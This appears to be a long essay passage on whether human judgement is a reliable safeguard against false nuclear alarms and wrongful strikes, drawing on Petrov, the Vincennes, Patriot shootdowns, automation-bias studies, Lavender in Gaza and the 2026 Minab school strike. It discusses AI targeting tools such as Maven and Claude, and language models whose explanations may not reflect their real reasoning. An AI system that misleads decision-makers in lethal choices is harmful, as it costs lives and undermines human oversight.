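Engineers could have written both of Petrov's reasons into a program. One rule could have marked any report of fewer than, say, 20 missiles as doubtful, and another could have required waiting for radar confirmation. A program might have weighed the radar evidence better than Petrov did. By most accounts he decided within about five minutes, before real missiles would have come into the radars' view, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at that point.

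Petrov's doubts about the satellite system itself would have been harder to program. Its designers were proud that computers and not people assessed the signals, according to Podvig, so they had little reason to write a program that allowed for flaws in their own work. Someone also has to think of a rule before it is needed. An enemy who learned of a fixed rule could exploit it by beginning an attack with fewer than 20 missiles. An officer's judgment is less predictable, which makes it harder to exploit but also less reliable, since the officer on the next shift might have confirmed the alarm.

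Recognizing the American alarms as false took less insight. Officers compared a screen or a message with the sensor data, and a program could do that too if the same fault did not affect it. Depp and Scharre suggest that if armed forces use AI in nuclear warning, they could have two systems with different algorithms and training data check each other. This would help only to the extent that the two systems made different mistakes.

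### Checks that fail together

Each check between a false alarm and a launch can catch the error. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is the number of serious false alarms per year multiplied by the chance that a given alarm gets past every check.

Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year, and each of the three checks lets through one in 100. If the checks fail independently, their failure rates multiply, as they do for people who must all consent to a launch. All three then fail for one alarm in a million, which means a mistaken launch about once in 500,000 years. Now suppose that one false alarm in 1,000 has some feature that gets it past all three checks. That would mean a mistaken launch about once in 500 years. Improving the individual checks would hardly help unless it also fixed the shared weakness.

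The 1979 alarm had a shared weakness of this kind. Four command centres showed the same attack, but they were all repeating one computer's mistake, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real. Calling the sensor stations exposed the error because the test data had not reached them. Likewise, Arkhipov was useful on B-59's tower because he had seen something the captain had not.

A crisis can weaken all three checks at once. Sensor operators expect an attack, NORAD needs less evidence to be highly confident, and leaders are more willing to believe what they hear. If a crisis made each check five times as likely to pass a false alarm, a false alarm would be 125 times as likely to get through all three.

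Frequent false alarms can also make staff too sceptical of warnings. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. According to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), the duty officer should then have brought Brzezinski and Brown into an emergency call, but did not. This did no harm because there was no missile, but in a real attack the delay would have used up some of the few minutes the president had to respond.

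### An estimate of the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues built a detailed version of the filter model for the United States and Russia. It estimates how often a leader would launch missiles in response to a false alarm, believing he was retaliating. They used the alarm rates for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that a crisis like the one in 1962 happens about once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days. Because many inputs were uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

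| Assumption about leaders | Mean yearly risk | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. The top of the range is 350 times the bottom in the first row and 5,000 times the bottom in the second. These ranges are wide enough to cover most of the disagreement about whether people are a good safeguard.

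Much of the uncertainty concerns what leaders would do. The model's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives an average probability of one third that a leader would launch after a false alarm in a calm period, based on a single case, the Norwegian rocket, in which the leader did not launch. There were no cases during a crisis, so the model treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. These are conventional statistical choices when there is almost no evidence, but we can learn very little from them about real presidents.

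The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures resemble American ones. If Podvig is right that Moscow would have waited for nuclear explosions, the model overstates the Russian part of the risk, at least for the Soviet period. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that their figure for crises is probably too high. But the model leaves out many ways the system could fail, which would make its estimates too low. NORAD has not released its alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so nobody outside government can update the estimates.

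The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed that the other was doing so, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm, and the median risk in the first row would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one country did this, the risk would fall to 0.5%. These results also depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that giving people more time can reduce the risk substantially without changing who makes the decision.

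### What survival can prove

Decades without a nuclear war are some evidence that the checks work. If the yearly risk were constant at *u*, the chance of getting through *n* years would be (1 − *u*)ⁿ. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war from 1975 to 2012 are strong evidence against a yearly risk above 8%. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. The 71 years from then to the end of 2025 lower the 8% figure to about 4%. But a yearly risk of 1% would still have left a 49% chance of getting through those 71 years, so survival cannot show that the risk is acceptably low.

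Survivorship bias may weaken the evidence further. If 1,000 worlds had a yearly risk of nuclear war of 2% and another 1,000 had a risk of 0.1%, about 240 of the riskier worlds and 930 of the safer ones would escape nuclear war for 71 years. A world picked at random from those that escaped would probably be one of the safer ones. But if nuclear war killed everyone, historians would exist only in worlds that had escaped, and they would all find a record without nuclear war, whatever the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record would be evidence of safety. The problem is less severe for the Cold War, because a nuclear war in 1962 or 1983 would probably have left many people alive to write about it.

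In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how much of this record was due to good design and how much to luck. He found more support for the theory of "normal accidents" than for the view that organisations can do dangerous work very safely if they train hard, keep backups and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theory says that in complex systems with closely connected parts, small failures will sometimes combine unexpectedly. Sagan argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than admit that parts of the command system were badly designed.

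Events after the November 1979 alarm partly support him. On 5 and 6 March 1980 test data again entered the warning system as if it were real, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). But NORAD had learned something. It recognised the first of these errors immediately, and it did not launch fighters during the June alarms as it had in November. It also moved its tests to a separate computer, though only after a serious alarm had forced it to spend the money.

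The timing of the false alarms shows the role of luck more clearly. Sagan pointed out that they might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political confrontation. Odom (1980) reported to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that a Soviet test in March 1980 led to a threat assessment call because one missile's possible path included Alaska and part of Oregon. The chip failed less than three months later. If both had happened on the same night, the sensors would have detected real launches while the computer displayed 200 missiles.

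The public record of close calls is also incomplete. The submarine commanders kept quiet about B-59 for decades, and the United States disclosed a third false alert, from May 1980, only when it declassified Brown's memo to Carter. Secret cases could include worse decisions than the famous ones. Even a full record would contain no case of someone launching because they believed a false alarm, so it cannot show how often people make the right choice under such pressure. The only wrong choices we can study come from smaller disasters, in which an officer misread a radar screen and killed hundreds of people.

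## Why human judgement can fail as a safeguard

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing. Aegis saved its data on tape, so investigators could compare it with what the crew believed.

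### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The cruiser Vincennes was protecting merchant ships during the Iran–Iraq War. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), it and a frigate were already firing at small Iranian boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The plane flew almost straight towards the ships. One of the cruiser's two guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in its control room. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about seven minutes after the radar first detected the aircraft. He had known about it for less than four minutes, and his attention was mainly on the boats.

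| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, about 12,000 feet when Rogers decided to fire | Descending; several people remembered about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Some people remembered about 445 knots |
| Identification code | Only a code of the type that both civilian and military aircraft use | Also a military code linked with Iranian F-14s |
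| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Turning into a position to attack |

The F-14 report probably began with a sailor's mistake. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. The sailor in charge of identification queried the Airbus as it took off, then left his equipment set to receive replies from the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Investigators think he picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew kept that identification. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial plane, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

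The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer warned in every gap on the voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit their belief. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but did not. He testified that he had relied on people he trusted: "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

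Aegis may have added to the confusion. It first assigned the Airbus track number 4474, then changed it to 4131. About three minutes later, the shared network was using 4474 for an American aircraft about 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, and a Vincennes operator briefly called up that track. Investigators ruled out a mix-up because two aircraft never held the same number at once. But someone could still have asked about the old number, and 448 knots is close to the speed some of the crew remembered.

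Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. This strongly supports the view that people can make a sound system less safe. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude error was decisive. The aircraft had still come from an airfield with fighters, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Its pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not clearly identify the plane they were for.

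Aegis could not recognise an airliner either. American forces in the Gulf had instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a program that combined this label with the unanswered warnings might also have fired. The program would not have fired if its designers had treated a steady climb as a sign that no attack was coming.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft and decided it was not a threat. It was not going to pass close to his ship, it gave off no radar signals, and he knew that F-14s were poorly equipped to attack ships. Two of his sailors identified it as a civilian flight. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, the crew of the Sides was not in a gunfight, and nobody had persuaded them that a fighter was attacking. This suggests that the error came more from the conditions on the Vincennes than from a general human inability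 to read a radar display.

A pause would have saved Flight 655 only if someone had used it to look at the data, because time alone did not correct the crew's belief. More than nine hours later, the Vincennes crew still reported that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet. Crowe's first public account, in which he said the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor, was also wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

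### Two more airliners

Soviet commanders' expectations also contributed to the destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down the Boeing 747, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. An American reconnaissance plane had flown nearby earlier that night, and the commanders assumed that the intruder was on a similar mission. They also hurried because it was about to leave their airspace. The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, said years later that he had seen two rows of windows and knew it was a civilian type of plane. He did not tell his controllers, who had not asked, and he fired when they ordered him to.

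On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iranian investigators, the unit had moved its launcher without realigning it properly, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without the approval he needed.

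A machine might have prevented the 2020 attack more easily than the 1983 one. In 2020, software could have exposed the misalignment by comparing the launcher's radar picture with civilian flight data. In 1983, the important evidence was what Osipovich saw from his cockpit. He was in a position to notice the mistake, but he did not report what he saw, and his commanders did not ask him about it.

None of the three shootings started a war, though the Korean one added to the tension before Petrov's false alarm.

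### The Hawaii missile alert

People can also create false alarms. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency warned mobile phone users across the state that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

Federal investigators found that the employee who sent Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018 had believed the attack was real. Officials had first said that he chose the wrong item from a menu. A supervisor was running an unannounced drill around a change of shift, and the recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". Other staff understood that it was a test, but when the software asked the employee whether he really wanted to send the alert, he confirmed. The agency afterwards required two people to send an alert.

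The alert shows that a confirmation button helps little when the person pressing it is sincerely mistaken. A second person who had heard the word "exercise" could have stopped the message. The alert does not show that the United States nearly retaliated, because it went to the public and was not part of the military's warning system, which had detected no missile.

### Obedience, fatigue and one leader

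People make the most important decisions under stress and in a hurry, so how well they perform on ordinary days is a poor guide to how they would respond to a warning of nuclear attack.

Fatigue alone can have a large effect. In a 1997 experiment, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found that people who had been awake for 17 hours did a hand-eye coordination task about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. A nuclear decision is a very different task, but leaders and their advisers could easily be awake for longer than that in a crisis.

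Obedience can lead many people to act on one person's error. Most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed to the end when they could not see the victim, although the experimenter had no power to punish them. Military subordinates have far more reason to obey, and they usually assume that someone above them knows more. Because that assumption is often correct, they find it hard to abandon in the rare case when it is wrong.

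The danger is greatest when one leader's decision is final. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, Henry Kissinger told an aide that President Nixon could not take a call from the British prime minister because he was "loaded". Nixon still had sole authority over American nuclear weapons. When an interviewer asked President Trump whether anything could limit his power in the world, he replied, "My own morality. My own mind. It's the only thing that can stop me". The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs calls this a blunt but accurate description of nuclear decisions.

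Political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that choices in nuclear crises depend heavily on individual leaders' character and state of mind, according to H-Diplo's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023). For Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (2021), Onderco and Zutt interviewed senior policymakers, who expected that people would always make the launch decision. Onderco and Zutt argue that this trust in people is uncritical because some people seek risks when all their options look bad.

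### How many Americans would choose a nuclear strike

Survey experiments suggest that much of the public would not strongly resist the use of nuclear weapons. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked several hundred Americans in 2015 to imagine a ground war that Iran had started. The United States could fight on and win, losing another 20,000 soldiers, or end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. About 56% of respondents preferred the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% if it would kill 2 million.

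Approval was higher if the president had already chosen. Just over 59% said they would support a presidential order for either strike, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. The desire to save soldiers does not explain all of this support. In another version, the United States could have ended the war by letting Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, keep a spiritual role, but more than 40% still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

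The online survey in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* repeated the scenario in 2024 with 2,957 Americans, split about equally between men and women and between Democrats and Republicans. It varied how many American soldiers the ground war would kill:

- If the war would kill 40,000 soldiers, 50% chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 36% chose one that would kill 2 million.
- If it would kill only 100 soldiers, more than 20% still chose a nuclear strike.
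- When the story gave no number of military deaths, about one in seven did.

People's choices also depended on which options they had. When participants could choose only between the ground war and the nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people, 27.6% chose the strike. When the same participants were later also offered the strike that would kill 100,000, about 35% chose it and 5% chose the larger one, so total support for nuclear use rose to 40%.

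Much of that increase may be reasonable, since someone can consistently prefer a strike that kills 100,000 people to a ground war, and a ground war to a strike that kills 2 million. Better evidence of bias comes from comparing the two groups at the end, when both had the same three options. Of those who had first considered the smaller strike, 32% chose either bomb, compared with 40% of those who had first considered the larger one. The order of the options therefore seems to have changed the result by about eight percentage points. An adviser who began a briefing with the most destructive plan might have the same effect on a president, even unintentionally.

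### Fifteen minutes in virtual reality

Survey participants can choose without the pressure of a real crisis. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tried to reproduce some of that pressure in a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's authentication codes. The player is sitting at the president's desk when sensors report nuclear missiles heading for the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the player has 15 minutes to decide how to respond, and the retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

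In *15 minutes to save the world*, the journalist Julian Borger (2021) describes taking part in a simulated nuclear crisis for the Guardian. He had three options on sheets of paper but found it hard to read the details because people were shouting through his earpiece and from the screens in front of him. Even the most moderate option meant killing at least 5 million people. The sheets did not list waiting as an option, so a player who wanted to wait had to think of it unprompted.

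Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation in autumn 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they concluded that the results cast doubt on how far any president would make the rational assessment that American nuclear policy assumes. The simulation comes much closer than a survey to the decision a president would face after a warning. But none of the participants was a president, and they all knew the missiles were imaginary. Weiner and Kütt have released transcripts of the sessions and interviews, so other researchers can check their interpretation (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*).

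### Officials who held back

Senior American officials behaved more cautiously in Cold War wargames. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines declassified records of games in which nuclear war was possible. The players chose not to launch nuclear attacks, partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. According to the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, Pauly's main objection to relying on surveys is that the public does not make the decision.

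Expertise does not guarantee restraint. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes two groups at RAND that ran games about nuclear war in the early 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Both groups worked on the same problem for the same organisation, so the difference probably came from their training or the way they built their games.

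The survey participants and the officials in wargames also faced different decisions. Survey participants had to choose from a fixed list, in a scenario where a nuclear strike was guaranteed to hasten the end of the war and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Officials in a wargame could look for another option, argue about whether a strike would work and worry about the opponent's next move. They also had to justify themselves to colleagues whose respect mattered to them, while survey participants answered alone.

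These differences help reconcile the results. Officials with time, colleagues and a nuclear-armed opponent may be fairly reluctant to start a nuclear war. A president who has been warned of an attack and has a few minutes to choose from a short list of strikes may not be as careful. The Nuclear Biscuit is the better guide to the president's situation, though a simulation with few consequences can exaggerate recklessness or hide the effect of real fear.

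### What a fair comparison needs

People make mistakes, but that does not show that a machine would make fewer. American Patriot batteries, which are highly automated, also shot down friendly aircraft. A fair comparison would have to meet four conditions.

A fair test must give the person and the machine the same task. Software that classifies aircraft more accurately than a sailor would not necessarily make better decisions about when to fire. The test must also count both firing at the wrong target and failing to fire at a real threat. A machine that never fired would never shoot down an airliner, but it would not defend its ship. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired at the jet, and the investigation into Flight 655 lists the memory of that attack among the pressures on Rogers.

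A fair comparison must also give the program and the captain the same information. A program that received clean radar data would have an advantage over a captain who heard only his crew's reports. But giving the captain clean data on a quiet screen would remove the conditions that caused the mistake. Researchers would need to test people under realistic stress and machines with realistic faults, such as a misaligned launcher.

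The third difficulty is that the worst errors are rare, so a clean record, like the years without a nuclear war, is weak evidence unless it is very long. To be 95% confident that a system would wrongly attack fewer than 1 in 100,000 airliners, a tester would need about 300,000 independent encounters without an error. In 1988 there were more than 1,000 commercial flights a week in the Gulf area, so even if every flight counted as an encounter, the test would have taken nearly six years. The same calculation applies to human crews, whose record in the Gulf before July 1988 would have looked excellent.

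Simulation can supply the numbers, but the fourth condition is an adversary trying to deceive the system. Crowe pointed out that an attacking pilot might fly in a civilian air corridor and use a civilian type of transponder code. A program that trusted those signs would have spared Flight 655, but it would also have let such an attacker through. Testers can simulate only the tricks they have thought of, and a real enemy will look for others.

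No public study of a decision to fire seems to meet all four conditions. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses wargames with AI models. Such wargames can put people and machines in similar imaginary crises, but they cannot show how often either would make a rare mistake in a real one. The problem is worse for nuclear warning, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack to test whether anyone can recognise one.

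Removing people should also be compared with giving them better equipment. Rogers's screen could not display altitude, so he depended on men who were shouting incorrect reports of it. After the shooting, Crowe recommended that the Navy study a way to show on the captain's large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

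## When a person approves what a machine proposes

A better display helps a captain only if he looks at it and is willing to doubt what his crew or his computer has told him. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can make human approval almost irrelevant. If a person approves nearly everything, a weapon that needs approval will attack much the same targets as one that doesn't.

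### One proposal on a screen

Suppose a program proposes an air strike on a building, and an operator has two minutes to approve or reject it, with 30 more proposals waiting. Her screen shows a satellite picture, the label "militia headquarters", a confidence score of 92% and an approval button. It doesn't show that the picture is four years old, that the two intelligence reports behind the label both repeat the same database entry, or how often buildings with a score of 92% have turned out to be headquarters.

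The reviewer can approve a proposed strike with one click, but to reject it she has to write down a reason and defend it to a commander who wants the building destroyed. She may also expect more blame for a wrong rejection than for a wrong approval. Suppose she would get 10 units of blame for sparing a real headquarters, but only 2 for approving a strike on the wrong building, because she could point to the software. If *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, her expected blame is 2*p* if she approves it and 10(1 − *p*) if she rejects it. She would therefore minimize her expected blame by approving unless she is more than 83% sure that the proposal is wrong.

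After a disaster, the person who approved a machine's proposal may get more of the blame than she expected. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots got much of the blame, although automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

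Fear of blame could make an operator more careful if she can check the proposal. Blaming an operator who cannot check it does not improve safety, and it gives the people who chose the two-minute limit less reason to change it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies objects on its radar. It can fire at them automatically or leave the decision to its crew. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

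The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. According to the British board of inquiry, the software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew therefore thought they were under attack. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

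The board found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had poor contact with a headquarters that could see more of the sky. Patriot crews also learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

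On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews had been ordered after the loss of the Tornado to keep their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case the missile was real. But the system was in automatic mode and, in Scharre's account, fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone deciding to shoot.

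In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the transcript of a debate about AI in nuclear command, Scharre argues that the Patriot crews were only nominally in control because they did not understand the system. His argument fits the loss of the Hornet well. The crew that shot down the Tornado did make a decision, but their training had largely determined it.

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the war that took place. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. As with nuclear warnings, real attacks were so rare that even an accurate system would raise some dangerous false alarms. The task force recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

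### How readily people defer to a machine

People who rely on a machine may follow its bad advice, or they may miss something because it gave no warning. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, students did a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same gauges but no aid.

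In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether knowing about AI protects people from automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an answer, many participants received advice from what they were told was either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how reliable they described the adviser as being. Participants could then change their answer, which showed how often the advice changed their minds.

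People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. If soldiers respond similarly, a short introductory course could worsen automation bias by giving them confidence in the machine without teaching them when it fails.

In another experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision and became much less accurate.

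The participants in these experiments were not professional operators, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Soldiers work with a particular machine for months and could learn its faults. But the Patriot crews had learned in training to trust their system, so professional experience does not always prevent misplaced trust.

### The claim of 20 seconds in Gaza

The most serious allegation about human approval concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army treated its output almost as if a person had made the decision. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was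 a man.

According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for general use after a manual check of several hundred names found that it was right about 90% of the time. If both figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught only the errors in which the target was a woman, not those in which a man shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone.

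The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The denial is partly about what to call the system, since a database that scores or ranks people could still heavily influence analysts. But the army's claim that analysts examined every target contradicts the officers' accounts. Outsiders cannot inspect the records that would settle the matter, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation by sources who say they took part.

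How fast software can propose targets is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that another system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before that. If commanders want to strike whatever the software proposes, they must either hire many more reviewers or let each one spend less time on a target.

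### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school compound in Minab, Iran. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to KEYT.

Official findings about the cause are scarce. In OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an unnamed American official said a preliminary assessment put the United States at fault. The investigators' findings reached Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the strike, in April. But The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to delay publication until after the elections, while a Pentagon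 official said the investigation was continuing.

In its published conclusions, a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That finding concerns the legality of the strike and does not address what any software contributed to it.

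Claims about AI therefore come mainly from unnamed officials and have changed over time. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, while Semafor's sources blamed people (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials listed over-reliance on AI among several causes. Many other outlets repeated Bloomberg's account, but that does not independently confirm it.

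The software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images and other intelligence, and American commanders used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Reports disagree about the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

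The error seems to have been made long before the war. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

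According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made the same mistake as Skitka's students, who missed events because their aid did not flag them. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Both accounts could be true, since people can rely on a program for a check it was never supposed to make.

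Haste probably made the error harder to catch. Maven helped staff do work on target lists in minutes that had once taken hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials said that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the school site. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. An extra hour of review by one person for each target would have taken about 1,000 hours, or 50 people working 20 hours each, which is a large effort but small compared with the rest of the campaign.

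More time would not have been enough without better information. Semafor notes that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the military label unless they compared old satellite pictures with current ones. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This appears to conflict with the commercial pictures from 2018, so either the officials' imagery was older or poorer than reported, or they overlooked the school in it.

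The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that none of this reporting shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack. Former officials said in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

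Lawfare blames the institution more than the technology, but argues that AI lets bad data cause harm faster and on a larger scale. AI can also help find bad data. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to recheck the intelligence behind a target, and one of Bloomberg's sources said this had already found anomalies. Although faster targeting by AI may have contributed to the school's destruction, a program that looked for reasons not to strike might have prevented it.

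### How a summary could shape a nuclear decision

An AI system could influence a nuclear decision in the same way, even without authority to launch. Suppose a satellite reports five missiles, and software summarises the warning for the president. One summary might read "High confidence: five missiles will reach the United States in 24 minutes". Another might read "One satellite reports five missiles. Radars can't confirm this for several minutes. The satellite raised two false alarms last month". Both could come from the same data, and the president would decide in either case, but the second gives him reasons to wait.

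Lin imagines a system in which software handles everything from the sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation. The leader would still be in the loop, but would have only the information the software supplied and would find it hard to tell how reliable the recommendation was.

Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. Software that read only NORAD's processed data would have made that mistake, but software connected directly to the satellite and radar stations could have shown that the alarm was false.

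Language models add a difficulty because they write fluently. An officer who doubts a summary could ask the model to explain it. But Scharre points out that a model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer, which is sometimes true of people as well. A persuasive explanation could increase the officer's trust without providing any new evidence.

Shanahan warns that the software need not be part of nuclear command. He says an enemy might plant errors, for example by faking a video of a leader announcing an attack. He also expects automation bias to be worse in a crisis, when people are under stress and short of time.

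### The argument for AI in nuclear warning

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued against Scharre in the CSIS debate. She favours using AI in almost all of nuclear command, but not to release weapons automatically. Like Horowitz, she argues mainly that software would give leaders more time, because it can classify missiles and work out their flight paths faster than people can. Software might also catch signals that tired staff would miss, or remind a duty officer to call a conference he would otherwise forget.

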